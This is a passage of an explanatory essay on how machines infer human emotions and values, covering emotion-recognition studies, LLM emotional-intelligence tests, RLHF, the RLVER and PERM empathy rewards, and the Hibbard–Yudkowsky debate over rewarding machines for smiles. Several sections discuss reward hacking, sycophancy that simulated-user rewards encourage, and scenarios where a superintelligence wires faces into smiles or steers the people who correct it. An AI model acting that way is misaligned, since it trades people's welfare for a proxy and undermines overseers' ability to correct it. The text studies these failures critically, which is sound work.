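The model of Grace's mind leaves out the step of inferring her emotion from her face. Wu and colleagues assumed that observers can do this, at least in a clear context and a shared culture. Ong and colleagues add the step by considering every emotion the person might have, and asking how likely each one is to produce her expression and how likely her wants and beliefs are to produce that emotion. In the polite family, unwanted presents do disappoint people, but a smile is weak evidence of what they feel because disappointed people smile too.

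Ong and colleagues think people can recognise emotions from faces reliably but not perfectly. Intense good and bad events sometimes produce similar expressions, so a photograph of a screaming football fan may not show whether her team has scored or conceded. People from different cultures also read faces in systematically different ways. East Asian participants, for example, tend to look at the eyes longer than Western participants do. A machine trained on the judgements of one group may therefore misread people from another.

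Observers can use the situation to correct a misleading face. Suppose a man has just lost his job and is smiling. If losing a job and smiling are separate clues to his mood, an observer can combine them like this:

P(emotion | event, face) ∝ P(emotion | event) × P(emotion | face) / P(emotion)

Suppose a man smiles after losing his job. He must be either sad or happy, and an observer initially considers both equally likely. The lost job alone would make sadness 90 per cent likely, and the smile alone would make happiness 90 per cent likely. Together, the clues cancel out, leaving even odds. But if he smiles at everyone, and his smile alone therefore makes happiness only 60 per cent likely, the two clues together make sadness 86 per cent likely. Ong and colleagues found that a model of this kind accurately predicted how people combined the result of a gamble with the gambler's face or words.

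This correction requires knowing what happened, and a camera often doesn't capture it. A customer who frowns in a shop may be reacting to the prices or to a text message from her landlord. *Deriving meaning from others' emotions* (2015) observes that most studies of what people infer from emotions made the cause clear, so they reveal little about cases like hers. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* argues that research has focused too much on isolated textbook expressions, even though a fast-growing industry is building machines to read people's inner states.

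People also have reasons to fake emotions. Ong and colleagues describe a game in which participants could cooperate with a partner or act selfishly. Those who saw their partner smile after both had cooperated took the partner to be cooperative, and this affected how they played afterwards. Anyone who understands this can smile to win cooperation. If people knew that a machine was adjusting its behaviour to their expressions, some would presumably fake expressions to influence it.

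Better recognition software won't necessarily solve these problems. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) cites a claim that programs now match human accuracy, even on natural material. But Ong and colleagues say that researchers usually build emotion recognition models by asking people to sort expressions into categories, then training a program to reproduce their answers. Such a program learns what observers would think someone is feeling. If most observers would mistake a polite smile for delight, the program will probably make the same mistake.

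### Emotional intelligence tests for language models

Language models can work from written descriptions instead of faces. In an early pilot study, *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored 97 on a test of emotional awareness. French men average about 56 on the test, and French women about 59.

In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues gave five tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, and repeated each test ten times. The models answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56 per cent for the people who took the tests in the original validation studies. Every model beat the human average on every test. In one question, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret,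 relief or sadness. Relief seems the natural answer, because something he disliked has gone away.

The answer key for the test that includes Alfonso comes from appraisal theory. Of the test's 42 questions, 36 describe a situation and ask for the emotion, and the other six name an emotion and ask what caused it. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can predict a typical person's feelings from a clear description. The test does not measure whether the model can infer someone's values from their feelings. Making that inference with Bayes' rule requires both the ability to predict feelings and a prior estimate of what that particular person is likely to care about.

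The tests also require agreed answers, and questions about values often don't have them. In one question, a man starts a job where nobody is friendly, and the options include trying to talk to people, concentrating on his work, and having fun with his friends after hours. Experts decided which action was most effective. Their choice may be good advice for most people, but a man who took the job to pay for evenings with his old friends might reasonably prefer a different answer.

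The comparison with people may also overstate the models' ability. In one test, people say what they would think if their boss complained after they had finished a big project. They earn marks for thoughts that psychologists consider helpful, such as remembering the client's praise. Someone who admits that they would brood about their unfair boss and consider quitting loses marks, even if they know which thoughts would help. People averaged 56 per cent on this test and the models averaged 86, but some of that difference could reflect people's honesty about themselves.

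The models have probably learned something general about emotions from the enormous amount of human writing about bosses, friends and disappointment, rather than only memorising the tests' answers. The full list of questions is public for three of the five tests, so it could easily have been in the models' training text. But the models outscored people by 18 to 26 percentage points on those three tests and by 30 points on the test about the boss, whose questions are under copyright. Memorisation would not easily explain the larger lead on the copyrighted test. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Raters judged only 12 per cent of its scenarios to be very similar to an original, and the new tests were about as hard for people overall as the originals, though some were much easier and others much harder.

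The models' knowledge may not extend to harder cases. Schlegel and colleagues caution that real conversations are more ambiguous than their tests, and that tests developed in Australia and Switzerland may not suit other cultures. The six models they tested are also old by now. The 2026 study by Lv and colleagues included newer ones, such as GPT-5, but these still failed on hidden feelings most of the time. People often hide their feelings to be polite, so this weakness matters in the case of the woman with the teapot. Later models may do better, and nothing about the task suggests that they couldn't.

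Even a perfect score would not show how a model uses its knowledge. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. You can listen to him and risk being late, or tell him that the meeting is extremely important. A model gives up nothing by picking the kinder option, because it has no meeting to attend. Schlegel and colleagues claim only that the answers are consistent with cognitive empathy, which the con artist who preyed on the widow also had.

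## Training AI on people's reactions

A machine that can read a person's reactions can also learn from them. If a robot drops a cup and its owner groans, a program can record the groan as a low reward and make the robot less likely to hold cups that way again. Researchers have tried this with button presses, choices between two answers, facial expressions and, more recently, the moods of simulated people. Each method needs a rule for turning the reaction into a number, and the machine learns to do whatever raises that number.

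### Teaching with two buttons

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, lets someone train a program by pressing one button for good behaviour and another for bad. She doesn't have to be able to do the task herself, as long as she can judge how well the program is doing it. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, used TAMER to teach a program to play a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. Training goes like this:

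1. The program chooses one of 12 combinations of moving, jumping and sprinting for Mario.
2. The trainer watches and may press a button, which counts as +1 or −1.
3. People take a moment to react, so the program divides each press among Mario's recent actions, with the largest share going to the action the trainer most likely meant.
4. The program corrects a model that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each situation.
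5. It picks the action with the highest predicted reward, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose Mario runs into a monster and the trainer presses −1. Based on known reaction times, there is a 10 per cent chance that she meant his latest action, a 60 per cent chance that she meant the one before, and a 30 per cent chance that she meant the one before that. The program assigns the three actions −0.1, −0.6 and −0.3. If the model had predicted +0.2 for the middle action, that prediction was 0.8 too high, so the program lowers it.

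Li and colleagues' program considered only the predicted reward for Mario's next action, not any rewards that might follow, so the trainer had to look ahead. If Mario backs away from a pit to get a run-up, she should press the good button, even though backing away gains him nothing by itself.

The trainer's knowledge of the game saves a lot of time. Mario was scoring 120 points after 12 rounds of training by one of the researchers, while an ordinary reinforcement learning program needed about 500 rounds to play that well. But a more sophisticated program that learned from the game's own score reached 149 points after 300 rounds, which is close to the best possible score and higher than the human-trained Mario reached. Trainers also get tired, and in several TAMER studies they pressed the feedback buttons often at the start but rarely later on.

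### Choosing between two answers

It is hard to say whether a page of medical advice deserves a score of +1, but much easier to say which of two pages is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on these comparisons. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes training a reward model on pairs of answers as the predominant way to fit language models to people's general preferences.

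The reward model gives every answer a score r. A standard formula turns the scores of answers A and B into the probability that a person will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

In the earlier example of the man with chest pains, answer A tells him to get checked immediately, and answer B tells him it is probably stress. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), so the model predicts that 73 per cent of raters will choose A. It would predict 50 per cent if the scores were equal and 95 per cent if A were ahead by 3 points.

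At the start of training, the scores are more or less arbitrary. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, which predicts that 27 per cent of raters will choose A. If a rater chooses A, the training algorithm raises A's score and lowers B's, making a bigger correction the more unexpected the choice was. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

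Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Developers usually lower the score if the language model drifts far from its original behaviour, because the reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from.

The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 points to every answer's score would leave the predictions unchanged. So if a rater thinks both answers are dangerous but has to pick one, the reward model learns which answer she thought was better, but not that she thought both were dangerous.

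The formula also merges everyone's opinions into one score. If 73 per cent of raters prefer the soothing answer and 27 per cent prefer the warning, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring the soothing answer one point higher. Training then pushes the assistant towards soothing everybody, including a man having a heart attack. This happens even though the reward model predicts the raters' choices accurately, because most of them preferred the wrong answer.

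Merging people's opinions causes problems even when no answer is wrong. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), who trained a chatbot to be an emotional companion in *Echo-N1*, argue that no universal standard exists for an empathetic reply. A warm message may feel intrusive to a reserved user and natural to an expressive one. The right reply also depends on the moment. For example, a man who normally likes blunt advice may want only company on the night his father dies.

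Zhang and colleagues feared that human raters would judge replies by their own tastes instead of the user's. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, infer from each conversation what kind of person the user was and write five replies, graded from 1 to 5 from that user's point of view. The model then wrote an ideal reply, which the researchers paired with the weaker ones to train their reward model. The conversation's original annotator checked the grades. This is a sensible safeguard, but a plausible guess about someone's feelings is easy to approve, and the annotator might have graded the replies differently without seeing the model's grades first.

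The chatbot had a separate reward model for how human it sounded. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version of this model on isolated replies, it learned to score replies on their style, and the resulting chatbot replies sounded human but did not fit the conversation. They call this reward hacking, meaning getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. To prevent this, they trained the reward model on replies in context, including some conversations in which they had replaced the user's last message with one from elsewhere.

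### Learning from faces

Training an AI by pressing buttons or comparing answers takes extra work, but people frown and smile anyway. Reactions that people show without meaning to teach are called implicit feedback. Between 2016 and 2020, several experiments tested whether a program could learn from facial expressions. Some of them asked people to exaggerate their expressions, which made the feedback less implicit.

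In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) trained a program to choose a grip for picking up an object in a simulation inspired by prosthetic arms. If the user disliked what the program was doing, she pressed a button that deducted 5 points and sent it back to the start. A webcam tracked 23 spots around her eyebrows and mouth. From these, without being told what a smile means, the program learned a value function, the running estimate of future reward that some researchers compare to emotion. If a frown tended to come before a button press, for instance, the program would learn to predict a loss when the user frowned.

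In the hardest test, the program was given a new object in each of 15 rounds. It needed an average of 137 button presses across all the rounds, while a program without a camera on the user's face needed 624. But the comparison favored the program with the camera, because the other program received each object as an unfamiliar label and so could not apply what it had learned about earlier objects. The results also came from a single well-trained user whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible. In the simplest tests, with only two grips to choose from, the program without the camera did better.

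The program that could see her face learned to switch grips until she looked pleased, and then to move forward. This is a good way to satisfy a user, but it does not require learning which grip suits which object. If she had looked away, the program would have had no basis for choosing a grip.

Li and colleagues studied facial reactions with far more people. They set up their Mario game in a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 each trained a Mario for up to 15 minutes, and they kept the data from 498 of them. The program learned only from button presses, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult, but some visitors were told that it would also learn from their faces. Some could also see the scores of the relatives or friends they had come with.

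The researchers then trained a neural network to guess from two seconds of video whether a visitor had pressed the good or the bad button. When tested on people it had not seen before, it was right 66 per cent of the time for visitors who had neither competition nor instructions about their faces, and 78 per cent for visitors who had both. Random guessing would have been right about half the time. Competition and posing both made faces livelier, so the 66 per cent figure is probably the better guide to how much people reveal when they are not trying to.

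Li and colleagues then replayed the recorded games, replacing the button presses with the network's predictions. For three of the four groups of visitors, Mario learned only slightly better than with random feedback. For the most expressive group, he reached a score of around 10, compared with around 20 when the program used the actual button presses. This test was easier than real life because it included only moments when a visitor had pressed a button. A live system would also have to work out whether someone was smiling at Mario or at something unrelated to the game.

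Mario's scores fell partway through training, even with button presses. The researchers noticed that visitors had begun teaching him more complicated things, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points and required breaking his habit of always running to the right. The game's score is therefore a poor measure of whether the program learned what its trainer wanted, because it could fall even when a visitor trained Mario successfully.

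*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) came closer to learning from spontaneous reactions. The 17 observers knew a camera was recording their reactions for research, but nobody asked them to teach. They watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid the observers in proportion to the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care.

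A neural network learned to predict these rewards from the observers' faces and head movements. It then ranked the three events from best to worst more accurately than chance, using only an observer's reactions to another drive. The task was hard for people too. When six of the researchers tried it with the objects disguised, five did better on average than random guessing, but only one by a convincing margin.

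The network also worked in a small live test. Ten new observers each watched one drive while the program used their facial expressions to update its estimates of the rewards and change the taxi's route. In nine of the ten drives, the taxi earned more than it would have on average by moving at random. Cui and colleagues also applied the trained network to a different task, in which people watched a robot sort cans for recycling. When they combined the facial reactions of all the observers, the network's ranking of eight robot performances had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking, where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect.

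These results are encouraging, but the payment scheme removed a large part of the problem because the researchers knew in advance that everyone wanted the taxi to pick up passengers. They could therefore teach the network what a pleased face looks like by showing it faces from moments when the observer had just earned money. Researchers don't have the same advance knowledge of what a family wants from a household robot. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that their observers sat in an isolated room with nothing else to look at.

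Most chatbots have no camera, but a user's next message is also a reaction. If a man with chest pains writes "no, my left arm", the assistant has misunderstood him, and a developer could train it to avoid replies that lead to such corrections. Thanks and silence are harder to interpret. The man may thank an assistant that tells him it is only stress, but never write back to one that persuades him to go to hospital. Training that counted thanks as success would favour the first assistant, even if he needed treatment.

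### Rewarding a model for a simulated user's mood

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of practice, and few people would want an unskilled model to practise on thousands of distressed users. Developers can use simulated users instead. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project from the Chinese technology company Tencent, trained a small language model using only simulated users' moods as feedback.

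Each simulated user is a language model playing a character. It receives a personality, a detailed account of a problem in the character's life, and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. It also keeps an emotion score between 0 and 100. After every reply from the model in training, the simulator answers a fixed list of questions about what the reply was meant to express, whether it fits the character's purpose and hidden intention, what the character is thinking, and how the character feels about the reply. It then raises or lowers the emotion score by up to 10 points and writes the character's next message in a matching mood. The character says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and also ends the conversation if the score falls very low.

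The reward for the whole conversation is the final emotion score divided by 100. If a character's score starts at 40 and four replies change it by +8, −5, +10 and +9, the final score is 62 and the reward is 0.62.

The trained model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small by current standards. In the best version of the experiment, it had to write out its thoughts before each reply. Its average score on the Sentient Benchmark, a set of conversations with simulated users of the same kind, rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4. The share of Qwen's conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. The training did little damage to the model's other abilities, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 77.8 to 76.6.

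The model's style also changed. It began by offering structured solutions, then came to rely much more on praise and on empathy with feelings the user had not stated. It still rarely gave advice, but its advice now tended to raise the simulated user's mood, which it had typically lowered before training. This suggests that the model had learned something about when to offer advice, not just how to flatter.

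### What the emotion score measures

The word "verifiable" in RLVER's full title, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Emotion Rewards*, could mislead readers. In mathematics, a verifiable reward comes from checking an answer against the correct one. In RLVER, "verifiable" means that the simulator reaches each change in the emotion score through explicit steps that anyone can read. No real person reports how the conversation made them feel. The score is not arbitrary, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it correlates strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. However, it is doubtful that the score avoids the opacity of a learned reward model, as they claim, because the simulator is itself a learned language model.

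By default, the language model DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated users in both training and evaluation. The test conversations had new characters and stories, so Qwen could not have memorised them. But if DeepSeek-V3 responds too favourably to certain phrases or to praise, Qwen could have learned to exploit this, and the benchmark would have counted it as empathy.

Other tests suggest that some of the improvement was specific to these conditions. In casual conversations not about emotional troubles, the trained model's score rose much less, from 37.8 to 62.1. Its score also dropped from 79.2 to 59.6 when the simulated users were more reserved and accepted only replies that met their actual goals. Many real people are reserved, and Lv and colleagues found that language models have trouble with hidden feelings.

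A model trained on these more demanding users scored only 44.7 with reserved users, well below the 59.6 of the model trained on easier ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model early in training seldom gets positive feedback from strict users, and so has little to learn from. Developers therefore face an awkward choice, because the users who are easiest to learn from may also be the least realistic.

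An independent comparison by the PERM researchers found a much smaller improvement. On EQ-Bench3, a different test of emotional intelligence, Tencent's released model scored 61.8 out of 100. The original Qwen model scored 60.1, and 61.6 in its best of eight attempts. The two benchmarks measure different things, and EQ-Bench3 also uses a language model as its judge, so this result does not prove that the Tencent model learned nothing useful. Still, a sixfold improvement on one test and a gain of less than two points on the other suggest that much of what it learned applied mainly to its own simulated users.

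Some of the simulated users' wishes also reward sycophancy. RLVER used 500 training scenarios with eight kinds of hidden intention. In half of the scenarios, the user wanted analysis, advice or help with self-reflection, so a model that only offered comfort would have missed what the user wanted. But in 66 scenarios, the user wanted the model to agree that they were not at fault. The simulator was supposed to raise the emotion score when the model agreed, whether or not the user was to blame.

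RLVER's prompt also steers the model towards pleasing people. It says that the aim of a reply is to "improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". A good friend often does both, but should send you to hospital if you have chest pains, even if you are frightened and resent it. RLVER's reward depends on the simulated person's mood at the end of the conversation, so it cannot take into account anything that happens afterwards. It measures how far the model gave that person what they wanted, which can differ from both their values and their welfare.

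### Scoring empathy from several sides

PERM tries to correct for relying on one person's mood. Its designers, a separate team led by the University of Science and Technology of China, start from a psychological theory called the empathy cycle. According to this theory, a supporter has to understand someone, express that understanding, and have the other person actually feel understood. The model therefore writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply, and a language model acting as judge gives four scores:

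- resonation: how well the analysis identifies the user's feelings, their causes and any unspoken needs
- expression: how warmly and naturally the reply conveys this understanding
- reception: how supported the user would probably feel
- a bystander's score: whether the reply is clear, accurate and free of repetition and flattery

PERM rescales each score to lie between 0 and 1. It combines the first three with a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if any one score is low. Suppose a reply gets 0.9 for resonation, 0.9 for expression and 0.3 for reception. The ordinary average is 0.7, but the harmonic mean is 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.3) = 0.54. The bystander's score can then only lower the reward, because PERM subtracts half of the difference between that score and 1. A bystander's score of 0.6 lowers the reward by 0.2, to 0.34.

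The same Qwen model's score on EQ-Bench3 rose from 60.1 to 66.6 with this reward. When the researchers removed the bystander, which served as a check on flattery and padding, the overall score fell to 64.9 while the score for warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20. This is evidence that a reward based on empathy alone can push a model too far towards sounding nice.

PERM's several perspectives are less independent than they sound, because one language model, GPT-4o-mini, generates all of them. In an illustration from the paper, Emily, a mother at home with a sleeping baby, writes that the house is peaceful and quiet. The PERM-trained model replies that such moments can also be a little bittersweet, and the imagined Emily is delighted, because she is secretly exhausted and wants comfort. A real person who wrote Emily's message might simply be enjoying the quiet. PERM rewards the model for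 finding hidden feelings, but if the judge also attributes feelings to users that they don't have, the model will learn to do the same.

PERM's evaluation, unlike RLVER's, included real people. In a blind study, 68 participants preferred the PERM-trained model to the original for empathy in 62.5 per cent of comparisons on everyday scenarios and 68.8 per cent on harder ones. Compared with a model trained using a general-purpose reward model, they preferred the PERM-trained model for overall emotional intelligence 72.2 per cent of the time on the harder scenarios, but for empathy only half the time on the everyday ones. The participants were judging replies to someone else's problems, much as raters in ordinary RLHF do, so they did not experience the consequences of the advice.

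## Would a machine rewarded for smiles learn to care about happiness?

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed using human happiness as the reward for machines far more intelligent than people. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more capable machines as their "innate emotional values". These machines would be rewarded for people's happiness and penalised for their unhappiness, to create an emotion Hibbard called love. They would also learn to predict people's future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and treat those predictions as rewards.

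### Why Hibbard preferred emotions to laws

The best-known alternative came from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard objects that every system of laws contains ambiguities and conflicts, which is why courts need intelligent judges. Asimov's law doesn't settle whether a robot should drag a man with chest pains to hospital when he refuses to leave his sick wife. The law no longer protects people from machines that judge such cases themselves, and human judges will be swamped by the problems of machines much cleverer than they are.

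Hibbard compares laws to expert systems, programs that follow a fixed list of rules and never became generally intelligent. He thinks minds learn good judgement through reinforcement, so engineers should choose what to reward and let the machine learn the rest. He says the machine should have no interests of its own. It would still acquire some, such as making better predictions, but he considers these safe because it would pursue them only to make people happier.

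His criticism of laws is good, but it also applies to his own plan. "Happiness" too has unclear cases that someone or something has to judge.

### The wrong category

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought Hibbard's plan would destroy the world. His argument, as Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, sets it out, has roughly five premises:

1. The machine learns what counts as a smile from a limited number of examples that people have labelled.
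2. Many different rules fit those examples equally well.
3. Which rule the machine adopts depends on how its learning algorithm generalises, and this may not match what its makers had in mind.
4. A superintelligent machine could create things that none of the examples resembled.
5. It would create whatever earned the most reward under its rule, even if people found the result worthless or horrifying.

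The second premise can be shown with arithmetic. If an image consists of four squares, each black or white, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible images. A rule for recognising smiles classifies each image as a smile or not, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. If people label ten of the images, six remain unlabelled, and 2⁶ = 64 different rules agree with every label. A black-and-white image that is 256 squares wide and 256 high has 65,536 squares, which gives 2^65,536 possible images, so people could never label more than a tiny fraction of them.

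Yudkowsky gives a small dataset as an illustration. The machine trains on eleven examples and later, as a superintelligence, meets some new things, including nanofactories (factories that build objects molecule by molecule) and molecular smiley faces. Here are two of the rules it might have learned:

| Item | Label in training | Rule A: a person smiling | Rule B: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
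| Three smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car | No | No | No |
| A new smile | None | Yes | Yes |
| New frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories | None | No | No |
| Molecular smiley faces | None | No | Yes |

Both rules classify every training example correctly, and they would also agree on the next thousand photographs of ordinary people. But a machine that used rule B to maximize the number of smiles could fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, because they are much easier to make than happy people.

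More testing would help only if the tests included the unusual cases. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he admits may be a legend, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. After training on 100 photographs, it classified another 100 perfectly, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

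Yudkowsky thinks people immediately reject molecular smiley faces because they know what they want the machine to achieve, and the labels don't contain that information. He compares this to the dispute over withdrawing life support from Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. Nobody could have settled that dispute by studying pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, because the Greeks never had to consider such a case.

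The number of possible rules proves little by itself, because learning algorithms favour some rules over others, and often these are the ones people wanted. The network trained on museum visitors in Amsterdam, for example, had some success recognising smiles on people it had never seen. The argument depends mostly on its last two premises. An ordinary smile detector meets unusual cases by accident, while a machine trying to produce more smiles has an incentive to seek out such cases.

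### The right category, satisfied terribly

Now suppose the machine has learned a category that covers exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work well. Yudkowsky argues that once it became powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

The recogniser makes no mistake in this case. Its makers used smiles as a proxy for happiness, and the machine has found a way to produce smiles without happiness. Even measuring happiness directly might not be enough. In a 2003 exchange, Yudkowsky pointed out that a drug he called "euphoride" would also satisfy Hibbard's machine. People on a perfect happiness drug might really feel wonderful, but many would have refused it beforehand because they also value their work, their freedom or looking after their children.

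More accurate recognition could therefore prevent the galaxy of smiley faces but not the wired faces or the drug. The two sides often failed to address each other's arguments because Hibbard answered one danger while Yudkowsky had both in mind.

### Hibbard's replies

In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's smiley-face scenario was absurd. He thought that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build systems that recognize human expressions more accurately than people do, and tiny pictures won't fool them. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) adds that the scenario contradicts itself, since it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face, which even a simple neural network can learn to do.

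This reply is about the wrong category. In his answer to the email, Yudkowsky (2006) said that "The AI *is* the code", meaning that the machine isn't asked to check its recogniser for errors. It works for whatever the recogniser rewards. A machine could know that a molecular smiley isn't a person while its recogniser still rewards the smiley, just as a person can know that saccharin isn't sugar and still enjoy the taste.

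There is therefore no contradiction if the recogniser is much cruder than the machine that contains it. Hibbard's original plan seems to allow this, because "relatively simple machines" were to do the learning. His reply is stronger if the recogniser itself is superhuman. He is also right that engineers could add tiny smileys to the training examples and label them "no", but they can do this only for cases they have thought of, and Yudkowsky is worried about cases they haven't foreseen.

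*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later criticism of such scenarios, extends the charge of stupidity to the second danger. It observes that if a person proposed forcibly rewiring everyone's brain to make them happy, most people would think that person insane. They probably would, but they would be judging the plan by human goals. The plan might be quite sensible if the goal were to produce as many smiles as possible.

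By 2004, Hibbard had also changed his design so that the definition of happiness was no longer fixed. One part of the machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Another part would learn how to behave, rewarded according to the latest definition. If the machine began to count drawings as happy people, its human teachers could object and the definition would change. They could also decide that drugged bliss doesn't count, so in principle the new design addresses both dangers.

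Letting people correct a machine's definition of happiness works only while those people can still object freely. Yudkowsky answered that such a machine would end up mass-producing things that merely resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" The design is also circular, because the machine takes corrections only from those it already recognises as people. If it started to count mannequins as people, it would treat them as a source of corrections too. The design looks safest if the machine cannot influence the people it consults, but this is hard to arrange when its job is to make them happy.

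### Happiness in the long run

In an email about the exchange, Hibbard (2003) argued against the happiness drug scenario on the grounds that intelligence consists of predicting the long-term effects of one's behaviour. He said an intelligent machine would learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are lonely, ill or addicted to drugs. He gave the example that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but never considers drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

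This reply works well against short-sighted pleasing. If treatment would give the man with chest pains ten more good years, a machine whose reward counted those years would send him to hospital even if that made him angry. RLVER's reward would leave those years out.

Planning further ahead doesn't help if the bad option also scores well in the long run. Suppose an ordinary good day scores 6 out of 10 for happiness, and a day on a perfect drug with no side effects scores 10. The drug leads by 4 points over one day and by 40,000 over 10,000 days, so a longer horizon only increases its advantage. The same problem arises with wired smiles, since they would last just as long.

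Hibbard's example of his marriage is a better answer than his point about prediction, because he evidently cares about his wife and not just about how she sounds. He compares this to babies, who start by liking warmth, milk and smiles and come to love their mothers. Sotala similarly describes a child who still values her family after it stops providing food and safety. Hibbard claims that any truly intelligent machine would develop this way, but he gives no evidence from machines, and even people don't always do so. Some addicts, for example, understand what the drug will do to their families and still take it.

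### Valuing each person

Hibbard rejected the idea of rewarding a machine for average happiness, because it could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. Suppose three people have happiness scores of 8, 8 and 2. Their average is 6, but if the third person dies, it rises to 8. Hibbard wanted the machine to be like a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has more recently revived this image by talking about maternal instincts.

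This fixes a fault in how a machine might add up happiness, but a machine that values each person separately could still wire each face separately. *What is This Thing Called Love?*, a summary of Hibbard's proposal, briefly mentions a more useful safeguard, that the machine should "leave us alone when we want". Someone who doesn't want euphoride would then be free to refuse it. But a machine doesn't learn to respect refusals by counting smiles, and people often smile less when left alone. Its makers would have to add this respect as a separate value and teach the machine what counts as a refusal.

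Hibbard's best argument is probably that Yudkowsky's objection works against any definition of human values based on what a machine can observe. Safety rules that avoid such definitions have to use words like "friendly" without defining them, and an unscrupulous designer can interpret those words to suit himself. Hibbard is right that vagueness is dangerous too. But his argument shows that the problem is general, which Yudkowsky would happily accept, and it doesn't make smiles any safer as a target.

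### Does it help if machines see the world as we do?

Whether a machine learns the right category depends partly on which things it treats as alike. A machine that groups molecular smileys with other pictures is less likely to reward them than one that groups them with faces. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether programs learn values better if they judge similarity as people do.

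The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. Two hundred people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and compassion, with 20 people for each scale. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were to one another.

A simple program then learned each scale by trial and error. On every turn it chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to the average human rating. Its only other information about the actions was a table showing how similar each pair was, usually according to a language model. If stealing earned a low reward, the program also lowered its reward estimates for actions the table listed as similar. After 1,000 turns with half of the actions, it had to choose among the other half without further feedback.

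The more closely a model's similarity ratings matched people's, the better the program tended to do on the unfamiliar actions. The correlation was 0.63 for average moral rating and 0.35 for fairness. But human-like ratings gave no significant benefit for difficulty, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find difficult.

The researchers also compared the human similarity ratings with an arbitrary measure that treated actions as similar if their descriptions were about the same length. In 1,000 turns with unfamiliar actions, the program made about 18 immoral choices (those rated below 50) using the human ratings and about 438 using length. The gap was much smaller for compassion, with about 410 bad choices using the human ratings and about 562 using length.

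The results during learning were less clear. For some values, including morality, programs with more human-like tables made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues found that these choices were mostly borderline, and that the same programs made far fewer severely bad ones.

These results support Hibbard's hope that a machine can extend human categories sensibly, at least to new cases of a familiar kind. But the unfamiliar actions came from the same list as the familiar ones, and all the raters were English speakers in the United States. The program couldn't invent unlisted actions or interfere with the raters, so the experiment doesn't test the danger that a machine would wire people to smile.

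Wynn and colleagues also let nine language models choose the actions directly. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, so the task was too easy to show much about how the models differ. The models' success raises the question of whether language models have already learned the categories that worried Yudkowsky.

### Asking a language model what is good

Matthew Barnett thinks that to a large extent they have. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separates three things a machine might do:

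- understand human values
- give people a usable judgement of how good any outcome is
- care about bringing good outcomes about

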